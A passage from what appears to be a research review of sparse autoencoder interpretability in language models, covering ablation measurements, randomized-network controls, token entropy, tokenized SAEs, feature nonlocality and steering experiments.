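A latent fires at many tokens, and its effect can differ between them. Researchers usually ablate it where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that the dictionary then determines where its own latents are measured. Two SAEs can contain nearly the same latent but have it fire most strongly at different tokens, so the measured effects can differ partly because the text differs.

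Noël compared six SAEs that Google had released for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, pairing latents with similar decoder directions. The paired latents had the same top token only 30% to 48% of the time, depending on which two SAEs were compared. For two of the SAEs, even pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 shared a top token only 60% of the time.

To measure the consequences, Noël trained six more SAEs from the same random start, so that each latent had a counterpart in every SAE. Noël changed one setting in each, such as the learning rate, the number of active latents or the order of the text. Counterparts shared a top token 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% when tokens were picked at random from those where the latents fired. Agreement fell with more text, because each latent had more candidates for its top token.

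Part of the variance in measured effects reflects how far the SAEs disagree about which latents matter most. With effects measured at each SAE's own top tokens, this part was 7.6% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for the smaller Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same latents at shared tokens, it fell to about zero and 2.4%, respectively. A different rule for choosing shared tokens gave 6.3% for the smaller model, so part of the reduction there depended on the rule. Shared tokens were available for only 55% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B, and the SAEs agreed best on those latents.

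A related breakdown is more worrying for claims about single latents. When each SAE was measured at its own top tokens, differences among tokens for the same latent made up 67.4% of the variance, and differences among latents only 16.9%, so a latent measured at one token can rank high or low mostly because of which token it was. How strongly the latent fired and the token's position in the text explained almost none of this variation. The obvious remedy is to measure at several tokens and use the same ones for every dictionary.

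### Trained, soft-frozen and untrained dictionaries

Noël also compared the effects of latents from different dictionaries on the same trained network, measuring effect as KL divided by the length of the edit. Latents from a trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of latents from an untrained random dictionary (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42), but only 1.19 times the effect of latents from a soft-frozen decoder (1.02 to 1.39).

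The matched runs, in which only the freezing differed, show that this last ratio depends on how random the control is. It was 1.11 when the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.80 with their starting points, and 1.36 when they had to keep 0.90. Only the interval for the first ratio includes 1. This would be expected if a decoder soft-frozen at 0.80 has enough freedom to learn useful directions, and it is a reason for caution about the tie between trained and soft-frozen SAEs on RAVEL editing.

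A small share of latents can dominate the averages in such comparisons. Across nine of Google's SAEs, the top 5% of latents accounted for between 36% and 73% of the total ablation effect. Noël used a median-based ratio, which a few extreme latents cannot change much.

### Single-token latents, layers and SAE types

Randomized networks produce single-token latents more readily than any other type, so it matters whether these latents also affect the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using published SAEs for six models. For the ablations, they selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input vector than to any other's. They ablated each latent wherever it fired and recorded the change in the matching token's logit. As controls, they used other latents from the same SAE whose average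 activation was within a factor of two of the selected latent's.

In 178 of 208 layers, ablating single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did. But part of this effect may not require training. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The residual stream carries each token's vector forward, so even with untrained layers, such a network tends to give its current input token a high score. Ablating a latent that points along this vector would lower that score even in an untrained network.

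Two of the results suggest that the shortcut doesn't fully explain the effect. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate input and output vectors, so it doesn't have the same shortcut, but its single-token latents still had a significant effect in 31 of 32 layers. Cho and colleagues also compared single-token latents with other latents whose directions were just as close to a token vector, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. They did not run the test on a randomized network, which would measure the shortcut directly.

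The depth of the layer changes which latents look important, and in opposite ways for two measures. These are averages for Gemma-2-2B, over the first and last quarters of its layers:

| SAE type | Change in logit, early | Change in logit, late | Disruption of later layers, early | Disruption of later layers, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| JumpReLU (Google) | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |

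Deleting an early latent disturbs many later layers but barely changes the final logit, while deleting a late one changes the logit directly. Late latents disturb fewer layers partly because fewer layers come after them. Still, a researcher who measured only the final logit would conclude that early latents hardly matter.

The results also depend on the type of SAE. On Gemma-3-1B, single-token latents had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Google's SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues matched 627 latents from the two types by token and again found larger effects for BatchTopK. But when they varied only the activation function in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK ones. The reason for the difference between SAE types is unclear, though they suspect it lies in how the SAEs were trained. A latent's causal effect in one SAE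 is therefore weak evidence of what a similar latent would do in another.

### When deleting one latent isn't enough

A small ablation effect can also be misleading, because other latents may carry the same information. Suppose two latents for one concept each add 1 to a sum, and a later layer raises a token's logit by that sum, up to a maximum of 1. With both latents active, the sum is 2 and the logit rises by 1. Deleting either one lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the logit unchanged, so neither latent appears to matter when ablated alone. Deleting both removes the whole effect.

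Large dictionaries make this more likely, because one feature can split into several similar latents. Later layers can also compensate. McKenzie and colleagues mention earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network silently make up for a deleted layer. They found that the model sometimes visibly counteracts steering too, so a weak response to steering may mean that the network corrected for it.

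Cho and colleagues tried to measure redundancy by applying the network's output matrix to the activation right after an ablation and checking whether the deleted latent's token stayed within twice its previous rank. It did for 62% to 71% of latents in Google's SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models, and for 96% to 98% in a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and a model derived from it. They take the higher figures as a sign that other latents compensate. But the token would also stay within that limit if the deleted latent had contributed little to its rank. The two groups of SAEs also belong to different models, so the difference may not come from the SAEs.

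Similar decoder directions are not a reliable sign of redundancy either. If near-duplicates compensated for each other's removal, ablating a latent with a close neighbor should have a smaller effect. Noël found a weak correlation (0.22) between closer neighbors and larger effects in one of Google's SAEs, and no clear correlation in two SAEs trained for the study.

A better test is to delete latents together and compare the joint effect with the sum of their individual effects. A joint effect well above the sum suggests redundancy. Because redundancy can hide the effect of deleting one latent, a null result for a single latent is weak evidence that it is an induced feature. The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so researchers need to choose candidate pairs first. Deleting a whole group, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their 26 latents, avoids this problem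 but doesn't show which members matter.

### Detecting an input and driving an output

Most explanations of latents describe the text that makes them fire. Someone who wants to steer needs to know what a latent does to the output, which may not match that text. In 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov proposed an input score, which is high when a latent responds to a recognizable pattern in the text, and an output score, which is high when it has a recognizable effect on what the model writes. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to methods trained on labeled examples.

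This changes how to read AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues from earlier that year. Prompting steered Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters better than every method that changed their activations or weights, and SAEs were not competitive. Part of the SAEs' poor result may have come from choosing the wrong latents rather than from a lack of useful ones.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why knowing when a latent fires is not enough to determine what it does. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but steering along it does not change the output.

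Their general argument runs as follows. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be some output of the network, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ be the activations on the available prompts. Choose a vector $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ perpendicular to all the differences between these activations, and define

$$F_{\zeta}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1).$$

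$F_\zeta$ gives the same output as $F$ on every prompt, so any correlation or classifier based on the prompts is the same for both. But the effect of steering by $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ differs between them by $\alpha\,\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, which can take any value unless $\mathbf{d}$ lies in the span of the observed differences. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so this span had at most 10 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside it.

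A researcher with access to the weights can do better by computing the gradient of the output. The predicted effect of an edit is the edit's dot product with the gradient, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{Attribution} = \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\delta}(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

Guo and colleagues compared this attribution with predictions from a linear regression of the output on a latent's activity. They used GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For small steering steps, the attribution predicted the effect almost exactly, while the regression typically overstated it more than a hundredfold. For ablations, the attribution had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used only the latent's activity at the last token. It therefore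 predicted zero for the many latents that never fired there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Attribution ranked the latent with the strongest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the discovery method and 1 for the regression. These comparisons used steps as large as each latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, attribution's estimates were off by more than half their own value for most latents.

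Attribution is useful for choosing latents, but its accuracy is not evidence of learning, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small edit in any smooth function, including a network with random weights. Comparing the size of a latent's attribution with a control could be informative, but Guo and colleagues compared latents chosen by different methods with each other, not with random latents.

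### Reading a latent's effect from the weights

One can also estimate part of a latent's effect without any text. The residual stream carries the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ straight to the output matrix $\mathbf{U}$, so apart from the final normalization, the direct change in the logits is proportional to $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{d}_j$. The largest entries correspond to the tokens that the latent promotes. This estimate doesn't require choosing a token, but it ignores what the later layers do with the direction.

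Noël tested how much this direct path explains. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so the measure is the spread of the entries of $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\text{Alignment} = \sqrt{\mathbf{d}_j^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{d}_j}$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance of the token vectors. In one of Google's SAEs, its rank correlation with the ablation effect was 0.375, and in an SAE that Noël trained it was 0.264. In the random control dictionaries it was close to zero.

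A correlation of 0.375 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in ranks, which leaves most of the differences between latents unexplained. The correlation was also higher in the two earlier layers that Noël tested (0.35) than in the two later ones (0.09), although the direct path should matter most near the output, where few layers remain. Noël has no explanation for this. The weights therefore give a low-compute first guess at what a latent writes, which an intervention still has to confirm.

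### A test on a randomized network

All of these controls change the direction, the latent or the dictionary, but still use a trained network. They can show that a latent has more effect than its neighbors, but not how much of the difference would appear without training. Bricken and colleagues compared output effects in a trained and a shuffled network, but they tested whether the promoted tokens fitted the explanation, and with random output weights the tokens would fit only by chance.

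A more informative test would apply ablation to both networks and compare each latent with a control inside its own network. For latent $j$, let $\mathbf{c}_j$ be the direction of another latent from the same SAE, scaled to give an edit of the same length at the same token. The measure is

$$R_j = \frac{\text{KL from removing } z_{t,j}\,\mathbf{d}_j}{\text{KL from the control edit along } \mathbf{c}_j}.$$

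Raw divergences depend on the scale of the logits, so they can't be compared between the networks, but the ratio largely cancels that scale. Random layers are unlikely to be much more sensitive to one direction than to another of equal length, so $R_j$ should be near 1 for most latents in a randomized network. A wider spread would indicate effects of the architecture or the text.

The studies above suggest several details of the design:

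- Pythia would be a suitable family of models, because it has separate input and output vectors and avoids the single-token shortcut.
- The tokens should be drawn at random from those where the latent fires, with several per latent, so that neither SAE picks its own best case.
- The SAE for each network needs a frozen counterpart, to separate what the network learned from what the dictionary learned.
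- Latents should be paired across the two networks by explanation score and by how many different tokens they fire on.

The pairing lets the test compare individual latents. For example, a latent for "record" in a re-randomized network and a latent for "black" in the trained one both have explanation scores above 0.96. If such pairs had similar values of $R_j$, ablation would be no better than explanation scores at telling the two networks' latents apart. If the trained network's latents had clearly more extreme values, the difference would have to come from how its later layers use those directions, which random weights cannot reproduce.

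## Token variety and use of context

In a randomized network, a latent tends to fire on one token wherever that token appears, whereas some latents in trained networks respond to a topic or a turn in an argument that many different tokens can express. Researchers have tried to measure this difference by counting the distinct tokens a latent fires on or by testing how much the surrounding text affects its activation.

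### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues computed token entropy from the same top passages that the explaining model sees. For latent $j$, they added up the activation on each distinct token $v$ and divided by the total, which gives a share $p_v$ for each token. The entropy of these shares is

$$H_j = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{\sum_{t:\,v_t = v} z_{t,j}}{\sum_t z_{t,j}}.$$

A latent with 97% of its activation on "record" and 3% on "records" has an entropy of $0.97 \times 0.044 + 0.03 \times 5.06$, or about 0.2 bits. A latent whose activation is spread evenly across 16 tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Raising 2 to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is about 1.1 for the first latent and 16 for the second.

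The number of passages limits the entropy. If a latent fires on one token in each of 40 passages, its entropy can't exceed $\log_2 40$, or 5.3 bits, so a fair comparison uses the same number of passages for every network.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained Pythia models. In the randomized versions, it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more varied in later layers. The latents for "trainers" and "record" in those versions are examples of this low variety.

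The noise control had high entropy at every depth. It gives a repeated token a different vector each time, so no latent can specialize in one token, and each latent's activation is spread over many tokens. Ranking networks by entropy alone would therefore make noise look the most abstract.

The rise with depth may not be general either. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, measured the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. In Gemma-3-4B, latents were less tied to particular tokens in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. The reversal may occur because late layers increasingly prepare the prediction of a specific next token.

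### Entropy and explanation scores together

Entropy becomes more useful alongside the explanation score. Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other for single latents of Pythia-6.9B:

| Version | Token entropy | Explanation score | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise control | high | low | none visible |
| Randomized | mostly low | high for latents with few tokens | more tokens, lower score |
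| Trained | wide range | wide range | the same trend but weaker, with some latents high on both |

Only the trained network had latents that fired on many tokens and still had accurate explanations. This makes sense if random weights don't lead latents to group related tokens, because a short explanation can cover many tokens only if they have something in common. For example, in one network with random weights and random token vectors, Llama's explanation of a latent combines "Pul", as in Pulitzer, with "Looking".

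Researchers could turn the plots into a metric by setting two cutoffs from the randomized network, such as the values that 95% of its latents fall below, and reporting the share of trained latents that exceed both. Heap and colleagues don't do this, and they call their entropy analysis preliminary. With 100 latents per SAE, a share of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference but too large to compare neighboring layers.

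Such a measure would miss learned features whose pattern Llama overlooks, as it did with the latent for Procter & Gamble.

Token entropy also ignores context. In layer 8, a latent fires on "Development" in passages about an Economic Development Transportation Fund, an Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation. Its entropy is low because nearly all the activation is on one word. But "Economic" comes right before it each time, so the latent may depend on the phrase, which would require the network to combine two tokens. A latent that fired on "Development" in any context would have much the same entropy.

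### Why trained networks have single-token latents

Many latents in trained networks are close to single-token detectors. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a published set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reconstruct common token pairs. On inspection, more than half of the first 21 latents at layer 8 were of this kind, including ones for "Pier", "told" and "recipe".

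They give two reasons. First, an activation depends heavily on the most recent tokens. When they gave GPT-2 only the last three tokens of a text, the activation generally stayed close to the one from the full text, even in deep layers. Second, some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others in the training text, so an SAE lowers its average error most by learning the common ones. In line with this, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Larger dictionaries also had latents for smaller sets of tokens.

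The number of single-token latents a study finds depends on how it defines them. Cho and colleagues counted only latents that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants, while Dooms and Wilhelm counted latents that respond to a common token when the network is given that token alone. A latent that fires on "weeks", "months" and "years" could meet the second definition but not the first.

Ma and colleagues add a reason based on sparsity. They model an activation on reasoning text as

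$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. They assume a perfect dictionary with one latent for each direction. With the L1 penalty $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coefficient toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that are smaller than that.

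Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 varying directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75, so the cue survives. The coefficients of the other directions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25. The average squared length that remains of the varying part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u} \approx 0.014, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} = 2.5,$$

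or 1.4% of what was there. The SAE keeps the cue and loses nearly all of the rest, even though both were equally large and the dictionary had latents for both.

The result depends on the varying part having no sparse structure of its own. If each piece of reasoning used only a few of the 100 directions, their coefficients would be larger and could pass the threshold. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation, not as a description of how SAEs train.

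### A lookup vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to reconstruct the token separately. A tokenized SAE adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}(v_t)$, which depends only on the current token $v_t$, to the usual reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_{t,j}\,\mathbf{d}_j + \boldsymbol{\ell}(v_t)$$

The encoder stays the same. Each lookup vector starts as the network's activation for its token with no preceding text and is then trained. Since the table already supplies what the token alone predicts, the latents can specialize in what the context adds.

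In tokenized SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, fewer than 5% of latents responded strongly to any single token. These SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of standard SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents, although that count leaves out the lookup vector, which works like one extra latent. On layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, using reconstructions increased next-token loss by 7.6% with a standard SAE and 4.5% with a tokenized one. Both had trained on only 70 million tokens.

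To check whether the remaining latents used more context, Dooms and Wilhelm took each latent's top passage and gave the network only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the latent fired. More latents in the tokenized SAEs needed at least three tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, average complexity was 1.7 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 3.0 for the tokenized version. They caution that 20 latents are too few for a firm conclusion.

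However, a lookup table does not separate induced features from learned ones. At layer 8, even the activation for a token on its own has passed through trained layers, which may have added what the network learned about that word. For example, a network might have learned that "Pier" is part of a French name. The lookup vector would then contain that knowledge along with whatever random layers would have passed on. Ablations by Cho and colleagues also showed that single-token latents can affect the output.

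Dooms and Wilhelm tested only trained networks. On a randomized network, the lookup table should replace most of the latents that now get high explanation scores. If the scores of the remaining latents fell toward chance in the randomized network but stayed high in the trained one, explanation scores would again be informative about what a network has learned.

### Inserting tokens and rewording passages

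Changing the text is a more direct way to find out whether a latent responds to a word or to its meaning. Ma and colleagues did this with latents that other researchers might have called reasoning features. They collected ordinary web text and worked solutions with step-by-step reasoning, cut both into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in every piece. They then chose the 100 latents with the largest standardized difference (Cohen's $d$) between the two kinds of text.

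For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into the web text. Sometimes they put three tokens at the start, sometimes they scattered them or replaced other words, and sometimes they inserted phrases or tokens with their usual preceding words. The effect is again Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with insertions} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

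They kept the largest effect from any of these strategies. A latent counted as token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5, weakly token-driven from 0.2 and context-dependent below that, with a significance test at each level. These are the counts with mathematics problems as the reasoning text:

| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
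|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 (78 latents) | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In each of the 14 main combinations of model, layer and text, between 45% and 90% of the latents were at least weakly token-driven. The two Gemma-2 models had very few strongly token-driven latents. Each model had its own SAEs, so differences between models may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

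A latent can have a large $d$ even if the inserted tokens activate it only weakly. Suppose a latent usually reaches 20 on reasoning text. On web text it averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and after the insertions it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled standard deviation is 0.38, so $d$ is 1.05 and the latent counts as token-driven, although its average after the insertions is only 2.5% of its usual activation. Putting the tokens at the start of a text, which was the most effective strategy for 70% of latents in one model, may also exaggerate how much the tokens alone can do, because a token there has almost no context.

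The insertion test and token variety can also give different results. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, the selected latents were the least concentrated of any in the main experiments, with a median of 27% of activation on the top 30 tokens, yet 90 of the 100 were at least weakly token-driven. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B, with general questions as the reasoning text, the median was 74%, but only 64 latents were at least weakly token-driven. A latent can fire on many tokens yet need only a few of them to be present, or it can fire mostly on a few tokens but only in the right context.

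Ma and colleagues next looked for counterexamples to 248 context-dependent latents. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what each latent detects, then wrote text that fitted the description but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the passages that activated the latent most strongly. The text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it reached at least half of the latent's highest activation on those passages, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5% of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic prose.

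This is good evidence against calling those latents reasoning features, but a test that every latent fails can't rank them. It is also a search for failures, so a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly could fail as completely as one that detected a phrase. A graded score avoids this problem. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, adapted the paraphrase test by comparing each paraphrase with a shuffled version of the original passage, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. For a changed passage, retention is the share of the original activation that remains, after subtracting the activation $z_{\text{base}}$ on unrelated text:

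$$R = \frac{z_{\text{changed}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

The score is the median retention for paraphrases minus the median retention for shuffles. If a latent for the word "wait" keeps 10% of its activation in paraphrases and 90% in shuffles, it scores −0.8. A latent for changing one's mind that keeps 60% in paraphrases and 20% in shuffles scores 0.4.

### Feature nonlocality

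Injection and paraphrase tests require new text for every latent. Lin and colleagues proposed feature nonlocality as a measure that needs only gradients. Suppose latent $j$ fires at position $T$. For each position $t$ up to and including $T$, they compute how sensitive the activation is to a small change in the input vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ of the token there. They then convert these sensitivities into shares and take the entropy:

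$$J_t = \left\lVert\frac{\partial z_{T,j}}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}\right\rVert_2^2, \qquad q_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s \le T} J_s}, \qquad \text{Nonlocality} = -\sum_{t \le T} q_t \log_2 q_t$$

Nonlocality is 0 bits if only the current token matters and 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally. Lin and colleagues usually averaged it over the 32 strongest activations of each latent, using a window of 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits.

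In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name Robert had a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two tokens. A latent for relative clauses had 3.1 bits, and one for conditional language and uncertainty had 5.1 bits, equivalent to about 34 tokens. Explanations of latents often don't reveal this difference. For example, another latent in the same layer was also described as responding to conditional language and possibility, but had only 1.4 bits. The 1.4-bit latent apparently responds to particular words, and the 5.1-bit latent to a longer stretch of text.

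To test whether a latent's nonlocality is stable across kinds of text, Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 latents by nonlocality separately on encyclopedia articles, math problems and Python code. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations between pairs of these collections were 0.85 to 0.92 at layer 5 and 0.71 to 0.73 at layer 20. The averages for three layers of Qwen3-8B were 0.67 to 0.77, and those for Llama-3-8B were only 0.40 to 0.61. Measurement noise explains part of the lower agreement. At layer 15 of Llama, noise would have reduced the correlation for a perfectly stable measure to 0.76, but the actual correlation was 0.40.

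Nonlocality rose through roughly the first half of each network and then leveled off. In Gemma-2-2B, the rise broadly followed the nonlocality of the residual stream, which doesn't depend on an SAE. An increase with depth is therefore weak evidence about the dictionary. Comparing each latent with the residual stream at the same layer would be more informative.

Lin and colleagues also repeated the injection test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got nearly the same class counts as Ma and colleagues. Nonlocality matched these classes moderately well. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven latent, the context-dependent latent had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time at four layers, where 50% is chance, but the class averages were only 0.3 to 0.5 bits apart. Nonlocality correlated only slightly with the paraphrase score, with a rank correlation of 0.27 across 96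 latents, or about 7% of the variance in ranks.

### What nonlocality says about steering

Nonlocality can help explain why an intervention works. An earlier method selects latents for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text that makes the model more likely to comply. Lin and colleagues reproduced the method and found that 21 of the 25 selected latents had zero nonlocality. These latents fired almost exclusively on the first token of an unwrapped request, where the entropy is zero by definition because there are no earlier tokens.

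They then steered with each group separately on 404 wrapped requests. The 21 positional latents raised the rate of successful defense from 51% to 91%, while the other four left it at 50%. A random direction of the same length as the positional edit gave 63%. The intervention therefore worked, but the latents responsible for it detected a position in the text, not harmful intent.

As a way of choosing latents to steer with, nonlocality did less well. Lin and colleagues amplified the fifth of the latents with the highest nonlocality, the fifth with the lowest, or random sets of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent:

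| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | High nonlocality | Low nonlocality | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, MATH-500 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, MMLU-Pro | 44.0 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

On the DeepSeek model, steering with high-nonlocality latents raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but steering with random latents raised it by 3.6, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with nonlocality. The 1.0-point difference has a 90% interval from 0.0 to 2.1. On Gemma, every form of steering in the table lowered accuracy, and on Qwen the differences were small at all three layers tested. Lin and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model sometimes produces degenerate output when unsteered, which leaves more room for steering to help. They describe the experiment as a proof of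 concept and do not claim that nonlocality reliably predicts the effects of steering.

### Random layers mix positions too

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report nonlocality, injection or paraphrase results for a randomized network, so it is unclear how much of what these tests detect comes from training.

Nonlocality is the most doubtful of these metrics, because random attention also carries information between positions. Suppose a single untrained attention layer averages the vectors at all $T$ positions, rotates the average, multiplies it by a gain $g$ and adds it to the current vector. If we ignore the current token's small contribution to the average, its influence is 1 and each other token's is $g^2/T^2$. With $T = 128$ and $g = 1$, the other 127 tokens together have less than 1% of the total influence, and nonlocality is about 0.1 bits. With $g = 10$, they have 44%,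 and nonlocality is about 4.0 bits. This is higher than the value for the relative-clause latent in Gemma, even though the layer is untrained. A deep network would reach a similar value with a smaller gain, because each layer mixes the positions again.

Real untrained networks show this mixing. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports gradients for an untrained Qwen2-0.5B over 2,048 tokens. The input had the most influence at the beginning and end of the text and the least in the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives similar broad profiles from causal attention, the residual stream and positional encoding.

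The simple model gives every latent the same nonlocality, because the pattern of influence depends only on the attention layer, whereas latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B ranged from about 1 to 5 bits. The spread within a layer may therefore be better evidence of learning than the average. This would need testing, because a randomized network could still have some spread, since large random attention weights would favor some tokens over others. The random weights should also match the trained ones in scale, because changing the gain alone changed the result from 0.1 to 4.0 bits.

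In injection and paraphrase tests, a latent for "wait" in a randomized network would probably fire when someone inserts the word and stop when a paraphrase removes it. Ma and colleagues' selection step could even label it a reasoning feature, because "wait" is more common in reasoning text regardless of what the network has learned. Running these tests on a randomized network would show how many latents pass without training, and the trained network would have to exceed that number.

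### Wide context without an abstract concept

A learned latent can depend on a long stretch of text without representing an abstract concept. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Such a latent fires on many different tokens and could have a simple, accurate explanation, so it might count as abstract in a plot of entropy against explanation score.

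Some latents fire on long stretches of text but stand for different things in different texts. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered along 11 such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. These latents may mark whichever topic is active, in which case they would reflect a learned use of context but have no fixed meaning.

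Judging meaning directly avoids mistaking the use of wide context for abstraction. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 1,000 random latents from each of several SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B. A latent passed the blinded test if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document, shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 17.2% of latents passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. With the cue words removed, the chunk-trained SAE also detected 66% of cases in which a model backtracked in its reasoning, compared with under 5% for two token-level SAEs.

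However, averaging over a chunk could raise the first figure even without training. In a randomized network, the average activation over a chunk still roughly records which words occurred in it. Words such as "patient", "dose" and "clinic" tend to occur together, so an SAE could find a latent for medicine from the text alone. That latent would fire on varied wording and have an accurate explanation, and no single word would account for it. Running the same blinded test on a randomized network would show how much of the 34.8% consists of induced features of this kind.

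## Recurrence of features across training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different latents. A latent that appears in nearly every run is more likely to reflect something in the activations than one that appears in a single run, which could be an accident of the seed. Recurrence can therefore help rule out the fitting of the dictionary as a source of induced features. It can't rule out the text or the architecture, which are the same in every run, so a randomized network is still a necessary control. Researchers who ran that control found clearly higher recurrence for the trained network.

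### Matching latents

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs starts with matching their latents. Most researchers compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. Nearest matching assigns each latent in the first SAE to the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent has the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

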